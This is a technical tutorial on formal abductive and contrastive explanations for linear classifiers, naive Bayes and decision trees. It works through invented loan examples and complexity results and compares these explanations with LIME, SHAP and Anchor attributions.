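# Formal explanations of linear and decision-tree classifiers, compared with LIME and SHAP

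## What a formal explanation and an attribution each say

A classifier is a function that assigns one class, such as "approve" or "refuse", to every input. Lenders and hospitals use classifiers learned from data, and explainable AI is the field that studies how to explain their predictions to the people affected. Its best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature of the input a number meant to express how much it contributed to the prediction. This set of numbers is called an attribution. A formal explanation is a set of features with a proof that their values in the input guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

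The proof uses the weights of a linear classifier or the branches of a decision tree. The general forms of LIME and SHAP don't need access to these. They feed inputs to the classifier and use its outputs, so they work on almost any model.

### Two loan classifiers

Two invented classifiers, small enough to check by hand, will serve as examples throughout. All their features are yes/no questions.

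The linear classifier gives points for each "yes" and compares the total with a threshold. It approves a loan if

$$4a + 3b + 2c + 0.4d > 4.5$$

where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- $a$: the applicant has never missed a payment
- $b$: the applicant has a permanent job
- $c$: the applicant has savings
- $d$: the applicant's account is over a year old

The applicant to explain has all four, scores 9.4 and gets the loan.

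The second classifier is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision:

- If the applicant's income is unverified, refuse.
- If it is verified and there is no outstanding loan, approve.
- If it is verified and there is an outstanding loan, approve only with a guarantor.

The tree classifies two applicants. One has a verified income, an outstanding loan and a guarantor, and gets approval. The other has an unverified income, an outstanding loan and no guarantor, and gets a refusal.

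The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values, including combinations that no real applicant may ever have. It has sixteen points for the linear classifier and eight for the tree. An instance is one of these points together with the class the classifier gives it. In symbols, with $m$ features whose possible values are $D_1, \dots, D_m$, the feature space is $\mathbb{F} = D_1 \times \dots \times D_m$, the classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the classes, and an instance is a pair $(\mathbf{v}, c)$ with $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$.

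### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A set of features $X$ is sufficient for an instance if fixing those features at the instance's values forces the prediction:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

The set of all features is always sufficient but useless as an explanation. An abductive explanation is therefore defined as a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. For the refused applicant, "income unverified" is an abductive explanation by itself, since the tree refuses everyone with an unverified income. "Outstanding loan, no guarantor" is another, since the tree refuses everyone with both, whether or not their income is verified, and neither fact alone guarantees refusal.

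Both explanations are correct, but they differ in length. Only the one-feature set is a *smallest* abductive explanation, meaning one with the fewest features possible. Having no removable feature is a weaker property than being smallest, and informal descriptions in the literature sometimes confuse the two.

The "for all" in the definition separates a sufficient set from a rule that usually holds. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example with a classifier of animals. They used Anchor, a sampling method that looks for a set of features very likely to fix the prediction, to explain why the classifier labeled a pit viper a reptile. Anchor returned four features (no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins), but the same dataset contains a toad with all four, which the classifier labels an amphibian. The abductive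 explanation that the researchers computed has six features (no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail), two more than Anchor's, and the classifier labels every matching input in the feature space a reptile. Its precision, the share of matching inputs that receive the same prediction, is 100% by definition.

A contrastive explanation concerns how the prediction could have come out differently. It is a minimal set of features $Y$ such that changing values inside $Y$, and nowhere else, can change the class:

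$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$$

The refused applicant needs at least two changes to be approved, and two pairs would work: verifying the income and paying off the loan, or verifying the income and finding a guarantor.

With yes/no features, a contrastive explanation specifies exactly which features to flip to change the class. When a feature has many possible values, the definition guarantees only that some new value works, without specifying which. Partly for this reason, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) proposed a stricter notion in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. It also specifies the new values and the old values that must stay the same to guarantee the change of class.

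A contrastive explanation also doesn't have to be something a person can act on. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, imagine a lender that accepts employed applicants who are either male or property owners. The lender rejects Alice, an employed woman who rents. Her abductive explanation is "not male, not an owner". One of her contrastive explanations is gender alone, which doesn't help her as advice but could be relevant to a discrimination claim.

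### How the two kinds determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any one of its elements would stop it from being a hitting set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They built on a result about diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s.

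The refused applicant shows it:

| Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| {income} | {income, loan} |
| {loan, guarantor} | {income, guarantor} |

Income alone hits both sets on the right, and so do loan and guarantor together. These are the only minimal sets that do. The same check works from right to left.

A set of fixed features is sufficient for a prediction exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it includes no feature from some contrastive explanation, the features in that explanation can be changed so that the class changes while the fixed features keep their values, so the set is not sufficient. Conversely, if the set is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on the fixed features but gets another class. The features on which that input differs from the instance contain a contrastive explanation, and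 none of them are fixed. Abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the instance. Marques-Silva (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that, by the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations, a feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one. An irrelevant feature therefore belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction and to no minimal set whose change can alter it, which matters later for judging attributions.

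### A recipe for one abductive explanation

A simple procedure finds an abductive explanation for any classifier, provided one can answer a single kind of question about it:

1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value.
3. Ask whether some input that matches the features still fixed gets a different class. If so, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free for good.
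4. Move on to the next feature, until each has had its turn.

For the approved applicant of the linear classifier, step 3 is easy. Every "yes" adds points, so the worst that a freed feature can do is turn to "no", and it is enough to add up the points of the fixed features. Taking the features in alphabetical order gives:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
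|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b, c, d$ | 5.4 | $a$ stays free |
| $b$ | $c, d$ | 2.4 | fix $b$ again |
| $c$ | $b, d$ | 3.4 | fix $c$ again |
| $d$ | $b, c$ | 5.0 | $d$ stays free |

The result is $\{b, c\}$, which means that a permanent job and savings guarantee the loan, even for someone who has missed payments and opened the account last week. The procedure ends at $\{a, b\}$ if it runs in reverse order. The only other abductive explanation is $\{a, c\}$, and none of the three includes the age of the account.

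One pass through the features is enough because any set that contains a sufficient set is itself sufficient. If freeing a feature breaks the guarantee while many others are fixed, freeing it later, when fewer are fixed, would break it too. A classifier with a hundred features therefore needs a hundred checks. Marques-Silva traces the procedure to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions a view that it is already implicit in nineteenth-century work.

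Step 3 is the only difficult step. Linear classifiers and decision trees have fast, direct methods for it. For a neural network, the usual approach is to write the network as a set of constraints and give these to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them all. The solver looks for an input that matches the fixed features but gets a different class. If it proves that none exists, the feature can stay free.

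The recipe may not find a smallest explanation. For the refused applicant, freeing income first gives the two-feature explanation, although a one-feature explanation exists. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) use hitting sets to find a smallest one in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their algorithm tests whether a set of features is sufficient. Each failed test produces an input with another class, and the explanation must include at least one of the features that differ in that input. The algorithm then tries a smallest set that includes at least one differing feature from each of the inputs found so far.

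For the refused applicant, the algorithm starts with the empty set. It may find that someone with a verified income and no loan is approved, so the answer must contain income or loan. If it then tries income, it is done. If it tries loan, the approved applicant with a guarantor shows that the answer must also contain income or guarantor. The smallest set with a feature from each pair is income alone. In general, the number of solver calls can grow exponentially, while the simple recipe makes one call per feature.

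### Where the idea came from, and its several names

Two research teams arrived at the idea independently. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that compute a probability and output yes when it reaches a threshold. They observed that such a classifier, however it works internally, is a function from features to yes or no. They translated it into a decision diagram, a compact graph that gives the same outputs, and extracted explanations from the graph. They called these PI-explanations, after the prime implicants of logic. A prime implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that is enough to make the formula true, but is no longer enough if any condition is removed.

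Shih and colleagues use the running example of a university that admits an applicant when the estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5. The four features are work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and good grades. An applicant with all four has three PI-explanations. One consists of work experience and good grades, and the other two have three features each. The explanations were much larger on a real dataset, where Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House using sixteen votes. One Republican's classification had thirty PI-explanations, and the shortest contained nine votes.

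Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva started from abduction, which looks for hypotheses that would entail an observation. In their 2018 paper, the observation is the prediction and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. They queried a solver one question at a time instead of translating the classifier into a diagram, so their method applies to any classifier that can be written as constraints. They tried it on neural networks. The term "abductive explanation" comes from this line of work. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, treats the two perspectives as equivalent and prefers abduction because it extends more easily beyond yes/no functions.

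Darwiche and Hirth introduced a third name, "sufficient reason", in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Darwiche's later survey *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) confirms that sufficient reasons are the same as PI-explanations, and *ReasonX* (2026) still uses the term for explanations of decision trees. Contrastive explanations are also called "necessary reasons", a name from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022). The papers also use the abbreviations AXp and CXp, and "weak AXp" for a sufficient set that may include unnecessary features.

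### What LIME and SHAP return

LIME and SHAP both return one signed number per feature. The number is positive if the feature's value pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down, and its size is meant to show how strongly. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on inputs near the instance and returns that model's coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the output for this instance and the average output over a background distribution, which supplies values for the features treated as unknown. In practice, both methods usually estimate their numbers from samples.

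An attribution usually explains a score or a probability, whereas an abductive explanation concerns the class. In the university example, an applicant with work experience and good grades, who has applied before and failed the exam, has an estimated probability of admission of 0.9057. Passing the exam and applying for the first time would raise it to 0.9971. An attribution of the probability can divide this difference between those two features. But the class is "admit" in either case, and the only abductive explanation for this applicant is work experience and grades.

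The linear loan classifier has the same gap. The age of the account contributes 0.4 of the applicant's 9.4 points, so an attribution of the score will normally give it a nonzero value, but it does not affect the class of any of the sixteen possible applicants. SHAP can also be applied to the class itself, coded as a number, as Marques-Silva does in his theoretical work. The SHAP values then describe the same output as the abductive explanation, but they still average over inputs, whereas the explanation must hold for all of them.

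## Explaining a prediction of a linear classifier

The simple recipe may miss a smallest explanation, because its result depends on the order in which it frees the features. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) showed that sorting the features is enough to find a smallest explanation for a linear classifier.

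### The greedy algorithm

Write the classifier so that it predicts the positive class when

$$\nu(\mathbf{x}) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i > 0$$

For the loan classifier, $w_0 = -4.5$ and the other weights are 4, 3, 2 and 0.4. To explain a positive prediction:

1. Compute the margin $\Gamma = \nu(\mathbf{v})$, the amount by which the instance clears the threshold.
2. For each feature, compute the drop $\delta_i$, the amount by which the score would fall if that feature took its worst value and the others stayed put.
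3. Add up all the drops and subtract the margin: $\Phi = \sum_i \delta_i - \Gamma$.
4. Sort the features by drop and fix them, largest first, until the drops of the fixed features add up to more than $\Phi$.

Step 4 works because the features outside a set $X$ can lower the score by at most the sum of their drops. The set is therefore sufficient exactly when

$$\Gamma - \sum_{i \notin X} \delta_i > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \sum_{i \in X} \delta_i > \Phi$$

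The approved applicant scores 9.4, so the margin is 4.9. Each "yes" can change to "no", so each drop equals the corresponding weight. The drops add up to 9.4, so $\Phi = 9.4 - 4.9 = 4.5$.

| Feature fixed | Drop | Sum so far | More than 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (no missed payment) | 4 | 4 | no |
| $b$ (permanent job) | 3 | 7 | yes, stop |

The result is $\{a, b\}$. The other two explanations from the earlier example, $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, also pass, with sums of 6 and 5. Adding $d$ to a single other feature gives a sum of at most 4.4, so $d$ belongs to no explanation and is irrelevant.

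### Why no smaller explanation exists

Suppose the algorithm stops after $k$ features, but some sufficient set has only $m$ features, where $m < k$. The drops in that set sum to more than $\Phi$. The $m$ largest drops have a sum at least as large, so the algorithm would have stopped after $m$ features. This contradicts the assumption, so no sufficient set has fewer than $k$ features.

Computing the drops and adding them up each take one pass through the features. Sorting takes the most time, so the total time grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ features ("log-linear" time). The task resembles the knapsack problem, where one chooses items under a constraint on their total weight, and which is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves all cases quickly). It is easy here because every feature adds one to the size of the explanation. If some features counted more than others, for instance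 because applicants find them harder to understand, the swap could increase the total and the proof would fail.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) independently proved that smallest explanations of linear classifiers with yes/no features are easy to find. They used the same ordering to find the fewest changes that flip the class, by changing the features with the largest drops first until the sum of the drops reaches the margin. For the approved applicant, one change takes away at most 4 points, less than the margin of 4.9, but losing both the payment record and the job takes away 7. So $\{a, b\}$ is also a smallest contrastive explanation.

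### Refusals and features with many values

For a negative prediction, the worst value is the one that raises the score most. For example, an applicant with a clean payment record and an old account but no permanent job and no savings scores 4.4 and just misses the loan. The payment record and the account can't raise the score any further. A permanent job would add 3 points and savings would add 2, and either would be enough for approval. The only abductive explanation is therefore "no permanent job, no savings". The payment record is irrelevant to this refusal, even though it has the largest weight in the classifier.

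A numerical feature needs a lower and an upper bound. When explaining a positive prediction, the worst value is the lower bound if the weight is positive and the upper bound if it is negative. Suppose the lender replaces the yes/no question about the account with the account's age in years, which ranges from 0 to 20 and adds 0.4 points per year. An applicant with a ten-year-old account who answers "yes" to everything else scores 13. The margin is 8.5, and the account's age has a drop of $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, the same as the payment record. $\Phi$ is still 4.5, so "no missed payment, account at least ten years old" is one of the smallest explanations.

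The condition is "at least ten" rather than "exactly ten" because age has a positive weight, so a higher age can only strengthen the prediction. If the weight were negative, the condition would be "at most ten". These conditions cover more inputs than the exact values do and take no extra computation.

### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each class is and how often each feature value occurs within it. It multiplies these probabilities, as if the features were independent within a class, and picks the class with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the classifier then predicts the positive class when

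$$\log \frac{\Pr(\oplus)}{\Pr(\ominus)} + \sum_i \log \frac{\Pr(x_i \mid \oplus)}{\Pr(x_i \mid \ominus)} > 0$$

This linear classifier assigns a number of points to each value of a feature. A feature's drop is the number of points for its actual value minus the lowest number of points for any of its values.

In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a linear classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations they like. Only 10% of listeners are young, so the score starts at −2.19. The listener being classified likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4.

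| Station | Listener | Points for "young" | Lowest possible | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likes | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| 2 | dislikes | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| 3 | likes | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |
| 4 | dislikes | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

The margin is 2.56, so the prediction is "young", and $\Phi = 14.82 - 2.56 = 12.26$. The drops for stations 1 and 2 sum to 12.33, which is just enough to exceed $\Phi$. Station 3 counts heavily against the prediction, since older listeners like it far more often, but its drop is zero because the listener's answer is already the worst one for the prediction.

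### Listing every explanation

The same sorted list yields all the abductive explanations. The algorithm goes through the features from the largest drop to the smallest and decides for each whether to include it. It tries including first, and reports a set as soon as the sum is more than $\Phi$. Then it goes back to the last feature it included, leaves that one out, and carries on, provided the features still to come could bring the sum above $\Phi$. For the approved applicant:

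- Include $a$ and $b$: the sum is 7, so report $\{a, b\}$.
- Leave out $b$ and include $c$: the sum is 6, so report $\{a, c\}$.
- Leave out $c$ too: $a$ and $d$ reach only 4.4, so give up on this branch.
- Leave out $a$ and include $b$ and $c$: the sum is 5, so report $\{b, c\}$.
- The remaining branches reach at most 3.4, so stop.

No reported set contains an unnecessary feature. The sum was too low before the last member was added, and that member has the smallest drop in the set, so removing any other member would lower the sum by at least as much. Checking the remaining features keeps the search out of branches that contain no explanation, so the time between consecutive explanations is at most log-linear. Marques-Silva notes in his survey that the same ideas apply to contrastive explanations.

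The list of explanations can be long even when the wait between them is short. If a classifier has twenty yes/no features of equal weight and needs at least eleven "yes" answers, an input with all twenty "yes" has 167,960 abductive explanations.

In 2020, Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on real data. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets with up to 32 features each, and listed up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 instances. Some instances had only one explanation, while others reached the cap. The average was 29,207.5 and would have been higher without the cap, but with such a wide range it is a poor guide to a typical instance. Listing the explanations took 0.23 seconds per instance on average, and never more than 12 seconds. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, objected that people would struggle to interpret so many explanations.

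The older method of Shih and colleagues, which first translates the classifier into a diagram, handled 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 GB of memory. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on the other 9. For the 9 it handled, the translation took between one second and more than an hour. Even without counting that time, it was 4 to 20 times slower at listing the explanations.

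The researchers also ran Anchor and SHAP, mainly to see how often the features these methods pick are also common in abductive explanations. Anchor took an average of 1.55 seconds per instance and SHAP 99.58 seconds, while the greedy algorithm needed at most tens of microseconds per explanation. SHAP need not take this long on a linear model with independent features, because the SHAP values of the linear score then follow directly from the weights. The researchers remark that approximating a linear model with another linear model is of little interest.

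### Questions that stay hard

Finding an explanation is easier than proving that a feature occurs in no explanation. In the loan case, $d$ would be relevant if the drops of some set of other features added up to more than 4.1 but no more than 4.5, because adding $d$ would then raise the sum above $\Phi$. The possible sums of 4, 3 and 2 are 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so no such set exists. But each additional feature can double the number of sums to check.

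Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, compare a set of fixed features to a coalition of voters, which wins if the set is sufficient. For a linear classifier, each feature's number of votes is its drop. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) repeats the known result that deciding whether a voter in such a game can never change the outcome is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. When the drops are whole numbers that aren't too large, though, a standard table-filling method quickly finds all the reachable sums.

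It is easy to check whether a feature occurs in *every* explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) showed in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that it does exactly when freeing that feature alone can change the class. For a positive prediction of a linear classifier, this is possible exactly when the feature's drop is at least as large as the margin. The loan applicant's margin is 4.9 and none of the drops is that large, so no feature occurs in every explanation.

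Exact precision is hard to compute too. A clean payment record alone doesn't guarantee the loan, but the classifier approves six of the eight possible applicants who have one, a precision of 75%. Barceló and colleagues proved that computing this percentage exactly is intractable for linear classifiers in general, although a good approximation can be computed quickly. This matters for probabilistic explanations, which are allowed a precision below 100% so that they can be shorter. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) computes them for naive Bayes classifiers, among others.

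### More than two outcomes

With several classes, a linear classifier computes a score for each and picks the highest. The difference between two linear scores is itself linear, so we can test the predicted class against each other class separately, using different drops and a different $\Phi$ for each comparison. A set of features is sufficient if it passes every test. The simple procedure still works, but it needs one sum for each of the other classes.

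The greedy algorithm no longer guarantees a smallest explanation, because a feature may have a large drop against one rival class and none against another. Suppose the drops of the fixed features must add up to more than 4 against both class B and class C. Feature $x$ has a drop of 5 against B and 0 against C, $y$ has 0 against B and 5 against C, and $z$ has 4.5 against both. Choosing the largest drop against each rival gives $\{x, y\}$, but $z$ alone is enough.

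The same difficulty arises when a classifier can leave a case undecided. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) studied linear classifiers with two thresholds, which classify an input only if its score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one. For example, the lender might approve applicants with more than 5.5 points, refuse those with fewer than 3.5 and pass the rest to a human.

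For an approved applicant, the greedy algorithm works as before, but with a threshold of 5.5. $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ still guarantee approval, but a permanent job and savings together guarantee only 5 points, so an applicant with nothing else would go to the human.

An applicant with a clean record and an old account, but no job or savings, has 4.4 points and also goes to the human. To explain this, one must show that the score stays between 3.5 and 5.5. Keeping it from rising above 5.5 requires fixing both the missing job and the missing savings, and keeping it from falling below 3.5 requires fixing the payment record, so the explanation needs three of the four features. For numerical features, "at least" or "at most" is no longer enough, because a change in either direction could lead to a verdict.

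For such cases, Fernandes and Rocha use an integer program to find a smallest explanation, meaning a smallest set of features that meets both conditions. This problem is NP-hard, but in their tests on ten datasets, the average time per dataset ranged from 1.5 to 167 milliseconds. An earlier method, which calls a solver once per feature and doesn't guarantee the smallest size, took 0.2 to 65 seconds. Explanations were longer for undecided cases than for decided ones on seven of the ten datasets. In telling handwritten 3s from 8s, they averaged 533 of 784 pixels for undecided cases and 253 for decided ones.

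On the heart disease data, the explanations reported as smallest for undecided cases have 6.84 features on average, while the earlier method's have 6.61. A smallest explanation can't be longer than another explanation of the same prediction, so the two averages must cover different cases or contain an error.

Raising the threshold can also guarantee a minimum confidence, not only the class. In the original loan classifier, $\{b, c\}$ guarantees a score of only 5 points, while the applicant has 9.4. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) let the user set a minimum confidence for every input that the explanation covers. They tested this on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. For a linear classifier whose confidence rises with its score, running the greedy algorithm with a higher threshold gives the same guarantee.

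### Wrong bounds and split categories

The guarantee depends on how accurately the feature space is described. Suppose the lender also subtracts 0.1 points for every $1,000 of debt, and the approved applicant owes $5,000. The margin falls to 4.4. If debt can't exceed $20,000, its drop is 1.5, and $\{a, b\}$ still guarantees the loan. If the upper bound is $100,000, the drop is 9.5, which is more than the margin. Debt then occurs in every explanation, and the smallest one becomes "no missed payment, permanent job, debt of at most $5,000". With no upper bound, debt is in every explanation however small its weight. A naive Bayes classifier has the same problem when some value of a feature never occurs with the predicted class in the training data, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Marques-Silva and colleagues replace it with a large negative number, and mention smoothing the probabilities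 as an alternative.

A bound that is too tight is worse, because it makes the guarantee false. Under the $20,000 limit, $\{a, b\}$ guarantees a loan to anyone with a clean record and a permanent job. But someone who has both, owes $30,000, and has no savings and a new account scores 4 and is refused. Fernandes and Rocha scale every feature to between 0 and 1 and assume that it stays in that range. Such scaling commonly uses the smallest and largest values in the data, so a later input may fall outside the range.

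Categorical features cause a different problem because many programs one-hot encode them, splitting each into yes/no columns of which exactly one is "yes". Suppose a permanent job is worth 3 points, a temporary job 1 and no job −2. For an applicant who has a permanent job and a "yes" on everything else, the margin is again 4.9. If we treat the job as one feature, its drop is 5 and $\Phi$ is 6.5. The drops for job and savings add up to 7, which is more than $\Phi$, so these two features guarantee the loan.

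If "permanent job" and "no job" are treated as independent columns, their drops are 3 and 2. Permanent job and savings now reach only 5, because the calculation allows for an applicant who has a permanent job and no job at the same time. The explanation must therefore include the redundant condition "not jobless", which makes it longer than necessary, though still correct. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this by treating each category as a single feature. If a solver uses separate columns, one can add the constraint that exactly one of them is "yes", as Ignatiev and colleagues do.

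### Why the weights are not enough

Some of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that linear classifiers need explanations of this kind. One pointed out that people already rank the features by weight, and another that most practitioners would think of keeping the most influential ones. The algorithm is that simple, but a ranking by weight can mislead. It puts the payment record first even for the refused applicant, for whom it is irrelevant, and puts the age of the account last even when ten years of it count as much as a clean record. The drops correct this because they take the instance and the bounds into account. $\Phi$ also determines where to stop, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

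The weights of even a small classifier can be misleading about its overall behavior. The loan classifier approves exactly those applicants who have at least two of the three features, so the features are interchangeable for the decision, even though their weights are 4, 3 and 2 and a clean payment record has twice the weight of savings. Huang and colleagues use the same function as an example, written with equal weights and a fourth feature that has no effect. Recognizing such a pattern from the weights is hard in general. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set of features determines the class for *every* input is coNP-complete for linear classifiers, although the same check for a single instance only requires computing a sum.

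## Explaining a prediction of a decision tree

Explaining a decision tree's prediction seems to require none of the arithmetic that a linear classifier's weights need, because anyone can read off the answers that led to the decision. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) illustrate this belief by quoting the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that trees "rate an A+" for interpretability. On this view, the explanation of a prediction is its path, the series of conditions from the first question (the root) to the decision (a leaf).

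In the loan tree, the approved applicant's path has three conditions: a verified income, an outstanding loan and a guarantor. The loan condition is idle, meaning that the other two conditions guarantee approval without it. If the applicant had no loan, the tree would have approved the application one question earlier. Someone who treats the path as the explanation might conclude that having a loan helped the application.

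*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a path redundant if it has at least one idle condition. Two of the loan tree's four paths are redundant. On the other redundant path, the tree refuses applicants who have a verified income, an outstanding loan and no guarantor. The verified income is idle, since the tree refuses everyone with an outstanding loan and no guarantor.

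### Two ways to remove idle conditions

One method looks at the leaves that hold a different class. For each of these leaves, it lists the features whose values in the instance conflict with the path to that leaf. The approved applicant has two refusal leaves to consider:

| Path to refusal | Features in conflict |
|---|---|
| income unverified | income |
| income verified, loan, no guarantor | guarantor |

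No input can reach the leaf as long as one of the conflicting features stays fixed. An abductive explanation is therefore a minimal hitting set of the lists, which is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every list. In this example, the only such set is income and guarantor. In general, one can find such a set by starting with all the features in the lists and dropping them one at a time, as long as at least one feature from every list remains.

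Writing out all the paths can take up space that grows with the square of the tree's size. The other method avoids this by using the simple recipe that frees one feature at a time. To check whether a feature can stay free, it walks through the tree from the root, following only the matching branch at a fixed feature and every branch at a free one. If the walk reaches a leaf of another class, the feature has to be fixed again. For the approved applicant:

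- Free income. The walk takes both branches at the root and finds the refusal for an unverified income, so fix income again.
- Free the loan. The walk takes both branches at the loan question. One ends in approval, and the other leads to the guarantor question and then to approval as well, so the loan stays free.
- Free the guarantor. The walk now finds the refusal for a loan without a guarantor, so fix the guarantor again.

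There is one walk per feature, and each walk visits a node at most once, so the running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. A tree with 1,000 nodes and 50 features needs at most 50,000 node visits.

Both methods assume that every leaf can be reached by some input. Izza and colleagues found published trees that violate this, because the learning program had put contradictory conditions on the same path. A walk that arrives at an unreachable leaf makes a feature look necessary when it isn't, so the explanation stays correct but may be too long. Removing the impossible paths first prevents this and is quick.

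Izza and colleagues also encode the task as Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these statements are true, then so is that one". Programs can check a set of such rules in time proportional to its length. The encoding has a variable for each feature, which is true if the feature is free. It also has a variable for each node, which is true if every route from that node to a leaf of another class must stay closed. Call such a node guarded. The main rules are:

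- The root is guarded.
- If a node is guarded, so is the child that matches the instance.
- If a node is guarded and its feature is free, its other children are guarded too.
- A leaf of another class can't be guarded.

For the approved applicant, freeing income would make the first refusal leaf guarded, which the last rule forbids. The program frees features until it can't free another without breaking a rule. This version lets one add rules about which inputs are possible, such as "whoever has a guarantor has a loan". If the added rules are Horn clauses too, finding an explanation stays fast.

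### Explaining the path or explaining the applicant

The refused applicant's path has a single condition, the unverified income, and it isn't idle. But the path never tests the features of the applicant's second abductive explanation, "outstanding loan, no guarantor". The lists for the two approval leaves produce both:

| Path to approval | Features in conflict |
|---|---|
| income verified, no loan | income, loan |
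| income verified, loan, guarantor | income, guarantor |

Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations of a path from explanations of an instance. An explanation of a path uses only features that the path tests, and it holds for every input that follows the path. For numerical features, it gives the range that the tree tests, such as "age up to 25", instead of the exact value. Four kinds of applicants have an unverified income, and "income unverified" explains why all four are refused. The second explanation holds for only one of them, the applicant with a loan and no guarantor.

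Izza and colleagues prefer path explanations because these explanations depend only on the structure of the tree, not on who follows the path. That makes sense for someone auditing the tree. The refused applicant has more use for the explanations of the instance, since the second one shows that getting the income verified would not be enough.

The difference matters even more for contrastive explanations. The two lists in the table are the instance's contrastive explanations, and each pairs income with a second feature. The path's contrastive explanation leaves out features that the path doesn't test, so it contains only income. But an applicant who verified their income and changed nothing else would be refused again. Izza and colleagues prove that a contrastive explanation of a path is always contained in one for the instance, but it may omit some of the features.

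### Few contrastive explanations, many abductive ones

Each leaf of another class yields one list, and the contrastive explanations are the lists that don't contain a shorter one. A tree therefore never has more contrastive explanations for an instance than it has leaves of other classes, and a program can find them all quickly. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) proves this and also shows that it is easy to decide whether a feature is relevant, by checking whether it occurs in any contrastive explanation.

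A prediction can have far more abductive explanations than contrastive ones. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a tree with seven yes/no features and 21 nodes. For the input with seven "yes" answers, the class changes if the last feature changes, or if both features in any of three pairs change, so there are four contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation must contain the last feature and one feature from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Each further pair adds six nodes and one contrastive explanation, but doubles the number of abductive ones. With 200 pairs, the tree has 1,203 nodes, 201 contrastive explanations and $2^{200}$ abductive ones. Finding one abductive explanation for a tree of this size took only 1.71 seconds.

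Barceló and colleagues proved, however, that finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard for trees. The proof in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) uses minimum vertex cover, a well-known hard problem. Given a network of points and links, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every link has a chosen point at one end or both.

This becomes a question about explanations if every point has a yes/no feature and the classifier outputs "yes" when every link has at least one end with a "yes". A fairly small tree can represent this classifier. For the input where all points have a "yes", changing both ends of any link to "no" changes the class. An abductive explanation must therefore include at least one end of every link, so a smallest explanation is a smallest vertex cover. A fast method for finding either one would also find the other.

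Trees are thus the opposite of linear classifiers, for which a smallest explanation is easy to find but relevance can be hard to decide.

Izza and colleagues suggest using a solver to find a smallest hitting set of the lists. A quicker method is to repeatedly choose the feature that occurs in the most lists not yet hit. With $k$ lists, the result is at most $1 + \ln k$ times as large as the smallest explanation, though it may need a final pass to remove unnecessary features.

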